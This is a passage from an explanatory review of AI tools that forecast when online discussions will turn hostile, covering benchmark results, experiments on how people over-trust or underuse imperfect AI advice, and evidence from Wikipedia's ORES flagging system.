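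The benefit did not extend to the harder task of making a forecast after every comment. When Kim and colleagues used simulated replies in a similar way with Gemma2 on Wikipedia conversations, accuracy fell from 69.4 percent to about 67. A single forecast is also much less accurate if it is made early. Given only the first two comments, the systems that Zhang, McKeown and Muresan tested were right between 54.5 and 56.4 percent of the time, little better than guessing. With four comments, they were right 62 to 65 percent of the time. The signs of trouble mostly appear late, when moderators have less time to act.

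Fine-tuning may not be essential. In *Can LLMs Be Efficient Predictors of Conversational Derailment?*, Olpadkar, Bajaj and Barrett (2025) tested language models that had no special training for the task. They report results as good as the previous best, with warnings that came sooner.

### Much better scores on GitHub

The best published results are for GitHub threads. *Toxicity Ahead* describes a method with two prompts. With the first, a language model summarises how the participants are treating each other, leaving out the technical content. With the second, it estimates the probability of derailment from the summary alone. The researchers tested the method on 159 threads that derailed and 207 that didn't.

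With the language model Qwen 2.5, the method caught 86.2 percent of the derailments and wrongly flagged only 8 of the 207 other threads, for an F1 of 90.1 percent and a likelihood ratio of about 22. CRAFT's best F1 on the same threads was 58.0 percent, below the 60.6 percent that flagging every thread would score.

The threads were easier to forecast than CRAFT's original test conversations. The researchers left out 34 toxic threads where the hostility came without warning, and kept those where annotators had found an earlier point at which the discussion began to go wrong. The most common tones at these points were bitter frustration and impatience. The Wikipedia collection strictly excludes conversations with earlier rudeness, so it gives a model far fewer early signs of trouble. The researchers reported results for four thresholds on the same threads, and 90.1 percent is the best. They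 acknowledge that some of the threads may have been in the language models' training data.

A second GitHub collection, which other researchers assembled, gives a fairer test. It has 65 toxic threads and 243 others, and it may include sudden outbursts. Qwen 2.5 caught 84.6 percent of the toxic threads with a precision of 75.3 percent. This implies a false positive rate of about 7 percent and a likelihood ratio of about 11, which is in the same range as that of ORES's damage model. At a 1 percent base rate, about one alert in ten would be correct.

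This is the most encouraging result for forecasting tools, although it comes from only 65 toxic threads. It suggests that a model can be fairly accurate where trouble builds visibly, as it may in many live discussions that the Wikipedia test leaves out. A moderator who opened such a thread could probably see the trouble too, so a tool would help mainly by finding the thread sooner. Moderators often have little time to act. In the first collection, the first toxic comment typically came three comments after the discussion began to go wrong, and in 64 percent of threads it came within 24 hours.

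### Moving a model to another community

Few communities have thousands of labelled conversations, so most would have to use a model trained elsewhere. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* tested this approach by training models on conversations from one source (Wikipedia, ChangeMyView or GitHub) and testing them on conversations from another. Its scores are averages over training sets of different sizes, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies above.

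The paper's main model learns to forecast derailment and to recognise what people are doing with their words, such as complaining or criticising, at the same time. When the researchers trained it on ChangeMyView and tested it on Wikipedia, its macro-averaged F1 was 61.5 percent, almost as high as the 62.5 percent it reached when trained on Wikipedia. The loss was much larger in the opposite direction. A model trained on Wikipedia scored 51.2 percent on ChangeMyView, compared with 65.3 percent for one trained on ChangeMyView. CRAFT had the lowest score of all the models in that direction, at 44.6 percent.

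Models trained on GitHub scored only 34 to 36 percent on ChangeMyView, where random guessing would score 50. Putting every conversation in the same class would score 33 percent, so the models were probably doing nearly that. The likely cause is the threshold, which the researchers had tuned on GitHub. The main model's alerts were nearly worthless, but it could still rank conversations slightly better than chance. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 57.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for random ranking.

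With a threshold copied from another site, moderators could get alerts on nearly every conversation or almost none. A community that borrows a model should therefore set the threshold using its own conversations, or show moderators a ranked list, as Schluger and colleagues did.

### Newer models

The forecasters in these tests are weak by the standards of late 2026. Gemma2, Qwen 2.5 and the tested version of GPT-4o all date from 2024, and there seems to be no published derailment test of a 2026 frontier model. Their accuracies of about 70 percent are therefore not an upper limit on what AI can do.

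It is hard to predict how much a frontier model would improve on these results. Going from BERT-base to the far larger Gemma2 raised accuracy by about six points on ChangeMyView and three on Wikipedia. Some attacks depend on things that aren't in the text, such as a participant's mood, so no model could predict them from the conversation alone. Errors in the labels also limit any model's score. A fair test would need recent conversations, because a frontier model may have seen the existing ones, including how they ended, during training.

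### What a test without moderators leaves out

An offline test measures how often forecasts match the way conversations ended. It can't measure whether forecasts help moderators, because nobody acts on them during the test. To find that out, researchers would have to compare moderators with and without forecasts and count the attacks and unnecessary interventions in each group. Tran and colleagues recommend using forecasts to supplement a person's judgement, but they tested the models alone.

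A model helps a moderator most when it catches derailments that the moderator would miss, and overall accuracy doesn't measure this. In the 2018 comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that their politeness model was right on 80 percent of the pairs that the volunteers got right, or about 58 of 72. If the model was right on 61.6 percent of the 100 pairs the volunteers judged, as it was overall, it got only about 4 of their 28 mistakes right. It would then have repeated most of the volunteers' mistakes, and its forecast would have added little for a volunteer who had read the opening comments. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for CRAFT or Gemma2, although Kim and colleagues could make a small one from their records of how people and the model judged the same 84 conversations.

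## Experiments on how people use imperfect advice

Offline tests measure how often a forecast is right, but whether it helps also depends on what a moderator does with it. Psychologists have studied how people use imperfect warnings for decades, mostly with pilots, drivers and students acting as equipment operators. Newer experiments cover fact-checking and moderating online comments. Hardly any participants were moderators, and none had to predict an argument, so the results only partly apply to derailment forecasts.

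### Acting on alarms and relaxing when there are none

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means assuming all is well when it is silent. A patroller complies with ORES by opening every edit it flags, and relies on it by never looking at the unflagged ones.

False alarms mainly reduce compliance. People learn that the alarm is often wrong and respond late or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. People go back to checking for themselves after an alarm has failed to warn them, so misses mainly reduce reliance. Lowering the threshold therefore tends to make people slower to act on an alarm but more willing to trust that nothing is wrong when there isn't one.

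*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested this trade-off on student pilots, who had to keep a simulated aircraft on course while watching a small traffic display for possible collisions, or conflicts. In an experiment with 12 pilots, an alert caught 78 percent of the conflicts and gave false alarms on 29 percent of the harmless aircraft. In a follow-up with a lower threshold, it caught 91 percent and gave false alarms on 47 percent. Pilots complied less with the more sensitive alert, but they told conflicts from harmless aircraft more accurately and flew better.

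That false positive rate is close to CRAFT's 44 percent, but more than half of the aircraft in the experiment were on a collision course, so about 72 percent of the more sensitive alerts were correct. On ordinary talk pages, only 2 to 7 percent of CRAFT's alerts would be correct, so the cry-wolf effect should be much stronger there.

### The 70 percent cut-off

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tried to find out how reliable an aid has to be before it helps. From 20 studies they took 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people doing the same task without one. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because the study tested several levels of reliability and people did significantly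 better or worse at one level than at another that already differed from no aid. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, which explained 41 percent of the variation. The line crossed zero at 70 percent reliability (95 percent confidence interval 63 to 77), below which an aid was more likely to do harm than good.

Reliability here means accuracy, so this figure should be compared with CRAFT's accuracy of 66.5 percent on the balanced test set rather than its F1 score of 69.8 percent. Unlike F1, accuracy gives credit for harmless cases that correctly get no alert. If the cut-off applied to CRAFT at all, CRAFT would fall slightly below it, though well within the margin of error.

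Accuracy also depends on the base rate. If 1 percent of conversations derail, CRAFT's accuracy falls to about 56 percent. At that rate, a system that never raised an alert would be 99 percent accurate, far above the cut-off, but would not help moderators. ORES's English damage model got about 95 percent of its test edits right, but its F1 was only 42 percent.

The US Federal Aviation Administration faced this problem with a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) assessed whether the tool was accurate enough for the controllers' main radar display. It scored comfortably above the cut-off when they counted a large set of harmless aircraft pairs as cases where the tool had correctly given no alert, and well below it when they counted none of them, although controllers would have seen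 the same alerts either way.

Rein and colleagues also redid the synthesis. They kept nine of the 16 studies they counted in the original, dropping the others mainly for lack of a proper comparison with unaided work, and added three. They measured the size of each difference, whereas Wickens and Dixon had recorded only whether it was significant. The new line crossed zero at 65 percent reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent, and reliability explained only 24 percent of the variation. Just two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and without them there would have been no crossing point. The later work supports the idea that more accurate aids help more, but gives little reason to treat 70 percent as the minimum for a useful aid.

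Rein and colleagues also found no cut-off for precision. In one study they included, students looked for targets in an artificial search task with an aid whose alerts were correct only 23 percent of the time, the same precision as ORES's damage model at its setting for human review. The students did much better with the aid than without it. In another study, students in a flight simulator had an aid that caught every problem but also raised a false alarm on 80 percent of the occasions when there was no problem. Its alerts were correct 56 percent of the time, yet the students did far worse with the aid than without it.

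The likely reason is that the students searching for targets had no other task, whereas those in the simulator had to fly the aircraft, and every false alarm interrupted them. Similarly, the same forecasts could help a volunteer who sits down with a ranked list to look for tense discussions, but annoy one who gets them as pop-up alerts while editing articles.

### Accepting bad advice and wasting good advice

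People sometimes accept an AI's mistake even when the right answer is easy to work out. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this on working teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Dolan (2026) describes the design in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. More than 1,300 teachers each saw a piece of student work in their own subject, a checklist of what was right and wrong in it, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, since some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that an AI had given the grade and others that a colleague had.

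When the suggested grade was too low, the teachers' own grades were 22 percent further from the correct one if they thought the suggestion came from an AI. When it was too high, the label made no significant difference. The teachers also rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most said they did not want to use it. People's stated trust in a tool, including what moderators say in interviews, may therefore be a poor guide to how they will use it.

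The experiment compares an AI with a colleague, so it measures only the added influence of the AI label, not the whole effect of seeing a wrong grade. The direction of the effect is still worrying for derailment forecasts, because a high risk score is a harsh judgement about people who have not yet broken a rule. If moderators react as these teachers did, they will be least likely to correct false alarms.

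People also underuse good advice. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed people images of blue and orange dots in a ratio of 52 to 48 and asked which colour was more common. Forty adults recruited at an Australian university took part in the first of three experiments. They made some judgements alone and others with an aid that was right 93 percent of the time.

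Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants' results with seven models of how a person might combine their own judgement with the aid's. The best possible method weights each judgement by its accuracy. A much poorer method is to toss a coin whenever the two disagree, which gives an accuracy halfway between the person's and the aid's. If the aid is right 93 percent of the time and the person 80 percent, tossing a coin gives about 86 percent, which is worse than always accepting the aid's answer. The participants' results were closest to the two least efficient models and well short of the best possible method.

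### Fact-checking with an AI's probability

Agarwal and colleagues found both problems in the same people. The 2026 version of their fact-checking paper covers two experiments with about 3,500 American adults, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For most statements, they saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that the statement was true, and they could also search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and after every answer they learned whether the statement was true. The researchers had calibrated the probabilities, so about 70 percent of the statements given a 70 percent probability were true.

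In the first experiment, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and were right 73.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time, but it did well on different statements than people did. When it gave a probability of 50 percent, people were right 62 percent of the time. When its probability was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people would have done better by following it.

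The reason is easiest to see in odds. Independent evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, just as an alert does. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, or odds of 9 to 1. The person then finds independent evidence that is three times as likely if the statement is false as if it is true. This lowers the odds to 3 to 1, so the person should still answer "true". But someone who treats the same evidence as ten times as likely if the statement is false will put the odds at 0.9 to 1 and answer "false".

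Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people gave the AI's probability about the right weight but put too much faith in their own evidence. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29 percent were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16 percent were false. The same overconfidence could lead a moderator to step into a heated discussion that was about to cool down, and hiding the risk score would not prevent that.

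Participants also made less effort when the AI's prediction was more certain. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when it rated true and false equally likely. In the second experiment, showing the AI's probability at all reduced the time spent and the use of outside sources by 9 to 11 percent. The reduced effort did little to lower accuracy here. But Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which more precise AI advice cut effort by nearly 40 percent and people did better with a less precise AI.

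The second experiment also compared five ways of dividing the work. The table adds the AI's accuracy on its own.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI | – | 73.3% |
| AI if it is confident, otherwise people | Only the average for the statements left to people | 74.7% |
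| AI if it is confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

An AI that was wrong about a quarter of the time therefore improved people's accuracy by more than three percentage points. Letting the AI decide the clear cases helped more. Once it did, showing people its probability for the remaining statements added almost nothing. With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best mix of people and AI would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

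Moderators could not simply copy the most accurate arrangement, because accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. The method also works with other goals, so a researcher could repeat the exercise using net benefit instead. The finding about effort is more directly relevant, because nearly all well-calibrated derailment forecasts would be close to zero, and such forecasts could persuade a moderator to stop looking.

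### Experiments with moderation tasks

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, let people decide in advance where to trust a model that labelled comments as toxic or harmless. Participants searched a collection of comments for a word, looked at how well the model had labelled the comments containing it, and chose whether to make the word a rule. The model's toxic label counted only for comments that matched a rule. In a real system, moderators could review the other comments by hand or use a different model for them.

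The participants were 240 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Nearly two thirds said they knew little or nothing about content moderation. A quarter of the participants worked without the model and wrote plain keyword rules, like those Reddit's moderators give its automatic moderation bot. Half of all participants worked with Wikipedia comments like those the model was trained on, and the other half with Reddit comments.

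Combining the model with rules that took about ten minutes to write made its toxic labels correct more often than using the model alone. The combination also beat the plain keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model was too weak. Lai and colleagues had already run a version of their model on a Reddit forum to report toxic comments, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false alarms.

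Most of the rules people chose were swear words and slurs. These would be of little use for CRAFT, which has to pick out conversations that are still polite. Rules for forecasts would need to use other features, such as the topic, the length of the discussion or the page it is on. For instance, an administrator might trust the ranking on pages about living politicians and ignore it in discussions with only two comments.

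In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) had 454 Mechanical Turk workers act as moderators and choose one of four actions, ranging from allowing to blocking, for each of 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly prejudiced, and ten looked offensive but were harmless. Some workers saw no explanation, some saw only the name of the group the post targeted, and the rest saw a short explanation of what the post implied, written either by experts or by the language model GPT-3.5.

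| Explanation | Subtly prejudiced posts | Harmless posts that look offensive | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 56.0% | 61.8% |
| From GPT-3.5 | 46.5% | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| From experts | 51.3% | 63.7% | 66.5% |

The expert explanations made the workers more accurate on both kinds of difficult post. GPT-3.5's explanations made no difference overall, because they were sometimes wrong and people believed them. Only 60 percent of its explanations for the subtly prejudiced posts were correct. One post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same website, implying that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 explained it as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Of the workers who saw this explanation, 39.8 percent judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 percent of those who saw no explanation.

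That drop of nearly 16 points directly measures over-trust, though for a single post. The workers could read the whole post, yet the explanation misled many who would have understood it unaided. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 already explained 80 percent of the subtly prejudiced posts correctly. Better explanations should mislead people less often, but the experiment does not show that people would be better at spotting the remaining wrong ones.

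### Remedies for over-trust

The most obvious remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports that designs that force people to think for themselves, for example by asking for a decision first, can reduce over-reliance on AI. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this, but they calculated that an ideal combination of people's stated probabilities and the AI's would be 75.3 percent accurate, hardly better than the 74.9 percent of their best arrangement. Those people had already seen the AI's probability when they stated their own, so the calculation is weak evidence about the value of judging first.

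This remedy is hard to apply to a ranked list, because a conversation's position already reveals its score. A tool could instead show the ten riskiest conversations in random order, mixed with a few that CRAFT ranks low, and reveal the scores after the moderator has read them. The moderator would spend some time on the extra conversations, but the tool's developers would learn how often moderators spot trouble that CRAFT misses.

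Explanations have a weaker record. Those written by experts helped in the *BIASX* experiment, but a tool would have to rely on explanations written by a model, and these helped only when they were right. Workers who saw GPT-3.5's explanations were no more accurate overall than those who saw none, though 77 percent agreed that the explanations made them more aware of subtle stereotypes. The explanations also increased the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. An earlier paper, *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020), found that highlighting the words that led to a model's decision didn't help people spot its mistakes.

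Lai and colleagues found that a list of the model's most important words helped people write rules faster. But people tended to copy words from the list, and the researchers suggest reminding users to look for comments the model gets wrong.

Telling people how often the AI is wrong is easier. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports that such a warning makes people less likely to pick up an AI's bias. In one of its experiments, about 200 people classified samples with help from an AI that gave biased advice. Of those who had been warned, 93 percent said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 percent of the others. The warned group estimated the AI's error rate at 24.4 percent and the others at 20.5 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who accepted more of the biased advice also tended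 to find the AI more helpful, which is another reason not to judge a tool by how much its users like it.

The form of the warning probably matters too. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors the figures needed to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. The doctors got the answer right in 10 percent of cases when the figures were probabilities and in 46 percent when they were counts of patients. For CRAFT, "catches 77 percent of attacks" would be true on the 2019 test but misleading on a live page. If 1 percent of conversations derail, it would be more useful to tell moderators that "about 2 of every 100 flagged conversations end in an attack."

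However, an accurate warning about a tool's errors can also lead people to ignore the tool. This may be right if its precision is 2 percent and there are better ways of finding trouble. If the tool is worth using despite its errors, moderators would need to know that reading at random finds only 1 derailment in 100 conversations.

Finer gradations seem to make less difference. In the fact-checking experiment, three probability levels worked as well as the exact figure. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a "maybe" level to their alert, though some other experiments have. So the shades of red in ConvoWizard, the Reddit tool, may prevent less over-trust than they seem to.

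Showing scores only where the model is reliable is the best supported of these remedies, but mainly for tasks where an AI can classify many cases with high confidence. Lai and colleagues improved precision this way, and the best arrangements in the fact-checking experiment used the AI's judgement where its confidence was high. For derailment, a model would seldom predict an attack with high confidence. A stricter threshold would leave few alerts, and at a 1 percent base rate most of them would still be false. The remedy could work better if scores were shown only on types of page where past alerts had often been right.

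A missing score can also mislead moderators, who may assume a discussion is safe when the tool's developers only meant that the model could not make a reliable forecast. The display would have to distinguish "low risk" from "no forecast", or it would encourage moderators to rely on the model where it is weakest.

### Advice about something that has not happened yet

In most of these experiments, people could have found the right answer by looking harder. The teachers had a checklist, the fact-checkers had a search engine, and the workers in *BIASX* had the whole post. A moderator with a CRAFT alert can't check the outcome because it hasn't happened yet. Close reading can reveal that a forecast rests on a misunderstanding, such as sarcasm between friends, but not that it is wrong because somebody will apologise in an hour.

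Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, compared alarms that people could check with alarms that they could not. Participants in a laboratory played the operator of a chemical plant while doing a second task. When they had no way to check and at most half of the alarms were correct, most of them left a significant number of alarms unanswered. This happened far less when they could check, even if checking took effort, though people with a demanding second task ignored more alarms.

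Moderators are somewhere between these two conditions, because they can partly check a prediction by reading the discussion. CRAFT's precision on ordinary talk pages would be far below 50 percent, and its users are volunteers with other things to do, so on this evidence many would probably end up ignoring the alerts. They are more likely to trust CRAFT too much before they have seen many false alarms, or when a score is low, since a low score gives them no particular reason to read the discussion.

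People can learn how much to trust an aid if they find out when it was wrong. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after each statement. The students who forecast ChangeMyView conversations for Kim and colleagues also saw the correct answers, and they raised fewer false alarms in their second round. Moderators get clear feedback mainly from the discussions they leave alone.

A tool could record every alert after which no moderator stepped in and later report how many of those conversations ended in an attack. This would give moderators an error rate for their own pages rather than one from a balanced test set. The reported share of attacks would be somewhat too low if moderators step into the most dangerous conversations, because those would not be counted. Developers could correct for this by occasionally hiding a randomly chosen conversation's score from moderators and recording what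 happens, though some of those conversations would then end in an attack without a warning.

People can also check a warning by waiting. Wickens and Colcombe point out that warnings are less reliable the further ahead they predict, and that a pilot who delays a response has better information when making it. The same is true for a talk page moderator. In the 2019 test, CRAFT's first alerts came an average of three comments before the attack, so a moderator could often have waited for one more comment and still had time to act. But when the attack came in the very next comment, a moderator who waited would have been too late to prevent it.

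## What deployed moderation tools show

The 2022 argument for CRAFT rests on the assumption that ORES helps its users. Laboratory experiments are weak evidence for this, because patrollers have more practice than most experimental participants and choose their own work. Wikipedia's public records allow a more direct test, because they show what happened to an edit and whether anybody objected.

Some of the evidence comes from outages in Wikipedia's patrolling software. Halfaker and Geiger cite earlier research which found that during these outages, people had more work to do and readers were more likely to see vandalism. Automated patrolling tools therefore seem to help, but this research doesn't show how much ORES's scores add or what patrollers do when a score is wrong.

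### Edits just above and just below a threshold

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) measured how ORES flags affected 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. Halfaker also led the development of ORES. The flags appear in RCFilters, which puts coloured dots beside edits in the feed of recent changes and on watchlists, where editors follow pages they choose. A yellow dot means "maybe damaging", orange means "likely damaging" and red means "very likely damaging". By default, people see only the orange and red dots. RCFilters also shows whether the editor has an account and whether they have created a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile.

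To estimate the effect of flagging, TeBlunthuis and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. They included only edits scoring within 0.03 of a threshold, because flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones and comparing them all would not isolate the flag's effect. If the threshold is 0.300, edits scoring 0.299 and 0.301 are almost equally likely to be damaging, but only the second is flagged with a dot. If people undo edits just above the threshold much more often than those just below it, the flag is the likely cause.

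The thresholds differed between wikis and changed over time, so the researchers used server logs to find the one in force when each edit was made. They modelled the chance of reversal as rising smoothly with the score and estimated any jump at the threshold. Editors have little control over an edit's exact score, so comparing edits just above and just below the threshold is similar to running a randomised trial.

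An edit counted as undone if somebody other than its author restored an earlier version of the page within 48 hours. The table gives the estimated share of edits that people undid on either side of each threshold.

| Flag | Editors | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow ("maybe damaging") | All | 6% | 17% |
| Yellow | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
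| Orange ("likely damaging") | All | 25% | 47% |
| Orange | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Red ("very likely damaging") | All | 73% | 80% |

The researchers fitted separate models for each group, so the group figures don't average out to the figures for all editors.

A yellow flag roughly tripled the chance that someone would undo an edit, and an orange flag nearly doubled it. A red flag had a smaller effect, presumably because people undo most edits that bad anyway. The estimates for red flags are also less reliable, because bots on some wikis automatically undo edits above the red threshold.

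Unregistered editors, whom Wikipedia identified by their IP addresses, have long attracted suspicion. Just below the yellow threshold, people undid their edits about three times as often as registered editors' edits with similar scores. Just above it, the ratio was only about 1.3. At the orange threshold, the ratio fell from more than 2 to about 1.1. The gap narrowed because people undid many more of the registered editors' edits, while the increase for unregistered editors was smaller.

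TeBlunthuis and colleagues count this as a gain in fairness, since flags drew patrollers' attention to bad edits by people they usually trust. But they also found that ORES overestimated the damage done by unregistered editors, so an unregistered editor's edit is probably better than a registered editor's edit with the same score. Undoing both equally often would still be somewhat unfair to the unregistered editor.

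However, a yellow flag widened the gap between registered editors with a user page and those without one, who are mostly newcomers. It raised the chance of reversal from 5.6 to 18.1 percent for editors without a user page, but only from 4.0 to 7.4 percent for editors with one. Patrollers may not have been particularly suspicious of a missing user page to begin with, or flags may replace some of the cues patrollers use and reinforce others.

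CRAFT scores comments without using information about who wrote them, so it might draw administrators' attention to established editors they would otherwise leave alone. That could be useful, because administrators find it hard to deal with experienced editors who insult people. But the user-page result suggests that it is hard to predict who will get the extra scrutiny.

### Attention or over-trust?

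A flag can increase reversals by getting people to open an edit they would otherwise not have read. It can also lead them to undo an edit they would have kept on their own judgement, which is over-trust. The comparison measures the two effects together.

People left many of the edits marked with a dot in place, including about 83 percent of those just above the yellow threshold and about half of those just above the orange one. Some may have survived only because nobody read them, but patrollers who undid every flagged edit they read would have left far fewer.

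TeBlunthuis and colleagues also looked at disputed reversals, in which a third person restores an edit that someone else has undone. These should have become more common if flags were leading patrollers to undo many good edits. For unregistered editors, the disputed share of reversals fell slightly, from 3.08 to 2.81 percent at the orange threshold and from 3.33 to 2.92 percent at the red one. It showed no clear change at the yellow threshold, or at any threshold for registered editors without a user page.

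The fall in the share of reversals that somebody disputed doesn't show that flags lower the false positive rate of the whole system, people included, though the researchers take it as evidence that they do. The false positive rate is the share of good edits that people undo, whereas the share of reversals disputed is closer to 100 percent minus precision. Flags greatly increased the number of reversals, so the false positive rate could have risen even as the disputed share fell.

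Of 1,000 edits by unregistered editors near the orange threshold, people would undo about 335 without a flag, and about 10 of those reversals would be disputed. With a flag, they would undo about 502, and about 14 of those reversals would be disputed. The edits are about equally good in both cases, so the flag probably led people to undo more good edits. But the roughly 167 extra reversals brought only about 4 extra disputes, a lower rate than among the reversals that would have happened anyway. On this measure, the result is good for ORES, because the flag mostly helped patrollers find edits that deserved undoing, though it also led to a few more mistakes.

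Disputes are an imperfect measure of mistakes, however. A newcomer's small correction may have nobody else to defend it, and the third person may have seen the same coloured dot as the patroller. Either would hide some cases of over-trust.

The effect on unflagged edits is easier to interpret. If the 17 percent of edits that people undid just above the yellow threshold were damaging, then about 17 percent of those just below it were damaging too. People undid only 6 percent of the edits just below it, so about 11 in every 100 would be damaging edits that stayed up for at least two days. Patrollers seem to have taken the absence of a flag as a sign that an edit was fine, but they may just not have checked these edits, and they might have missed the same ones without ORES.

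TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare Wikipedia before and after ORES, but reversal rates varied too much over time for a useful estimate. So the study can't establish whether ORES reduced total vandalism or saved patrollers time, or whether the extra reversals drove newcomers away. Many edits with a yellow flag come from well-meaning newcomers, and earlier research found that newcomers often leave after someone undoes their work.

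The sudden jumps are a problem in themselves, because two nearly identical edits get very different treatment. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest sorting edits by risk instead, as the patrolling program Huggle does. The CRAFT prototype also sorts conversations by risk, but a moderator who always reads only the top ten creates a similar cut-off between the tenth and the eleventh.

Even if ORES causes little over-trust, CRAFT might cause more, because administrators can't check a forecast the way patrollers can check an edit. Researchers also have no equivalent of disputed reversals to count when a warning on a talk page is mistaken.

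### Errors that came to light after launch

Standard test statistics seldom reveal why a model makes mistakes. On Italian Wikipedia, according to Halfaker and Geiger, a volunteer called Rotpunkt set up a page where patrollers could list the new vandalism model's errors. Within hours, they had begun sorting the false alarms by theme, including corrections to the verb "to have". Because most non-English Wikipedias get some vandalism in English, the developers had given all the models a list of informal English words. The list included "ha" as laughter, but in Italian "ha" means "has". The developers removed "ha" from the Italian list, kept "hahaha", and released an improved model.

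Soon after ORES went live, people also reported that it was biased against unregistered editors. The developers tested this by having ORES rescore a set of edits as if an unregistered editor had made each one. The model in use at the time flagged nearly all of the edits as damaging, including the good ones. A gradient boosting model could still distinguish good edits from bad in the same test, and ORES later used gradient boosting for its English damage model.

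In another case, users preferred the version of a model with the lower F1 score. The model grades articles on Basque Wikipedia, and after a year of using it, editors noticed that it gave too much weight to category links, which file an article under a subject. The developers removed the links from the model's inputs. Its test scores fell slightly, but editors reported that its grades better matched their own idea of quality.

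All of these corrections depended on volunteers who noticed a pattern and developers who responded. Levonian and colleagues observe that feedback on Wikipedia's models usually starts with a single bad prediction someone notices while doing other work. Their website, ORES-Inspect, is meant to turn such observations into measurements. It contains 35.6 million edits people made to English Wikipedia in 2019 and the scores ORES gave them at the time.

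For example, an editor who suspects that ORES is unfair to newcomers first filters the collection to newcomers' edits. The site then selects edits where ORES's prediction didn't match what the community did. These are possible false alarms, which ORES predicted were damaging but nobody undid within a year, and possible misses, which ORES predicted were not damaging but someone undid. The editor labels some of these edits as damaging or not and gets a summary of how often ORES was wrong. Repeating this for experienced editors' edits would show whether its errors differ between the two groups.

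This method finds errors much faster than reading edits at random, but it can miss some when patrollers trust the model too much. If ORES wrongly flags a good edit and a patroller follows the flag, the model and the community appear to agree, and the site doesn't select the edit. The same happens when ORES misses a damaging edit and nobody else notices it. An audit based on disagreement works best where people judge edits independently of the score. For CRAFT, it would also have to account for conversations that stayed calm because somebody stepped in, which would look like false alarms.

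### Successors of ORES and tools that act alone

Wikimedia has moved ORES's models to Lift Wing and offers Revert Risk as their replacement. Levonian and colleagues note that their approach still works for ORES-type models on Lift Wing. The evidence about RCFilters is less certain to apply now, because it concerns flags based on ORES's scores and thresholds. With a more accurate model, patrollers might check less carefully.

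Wikimedia also has Automoderator, which uses Revert Risk scores to undo edits without waiting for a person. Each wiki's community chooses how cautious the tool should be, and so partly decides what error rate is acceptable, as Spanish Wikipedia's editors did when they stopped PatruBOT.

A bot that reverts edits automatically needs a stricter setting than a tool that flags them for people to review. At the 15 percent false positive rate that Wikimedia allows for Revert Risk when people review the flagged edits, a bot would undo more than 20,000 good edits a day on English Wikipedia alone.

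Large sites often combine the two kinds of tool. On Wikipedia, the bot ClueBot NG automatically removes the most obvious vandalism, and flagging tools leave less certain cases to people. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that fully automatic systems are usually considered suitable only for clear-cut misbehaviour. Even just above the red threshold of RCFilters, about a fifth of edits survived for 48 hours, so a bot that undid every edit in that range would have removed many that people were content to keep.

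However, a bot's mistakes can be easier to trace than a flagging tool's. The community could review all of PatruBOT's decisions in its edit history. When a patroller undoes a good edit because of a flag, the page history records only the patroller's decision.

CRAFT is too inaccurate to penalise anyone by itself, but experience with ORES supports using CRAFT to flag conversations, provided moderators read them themselves.

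### Hate speech on Twitter

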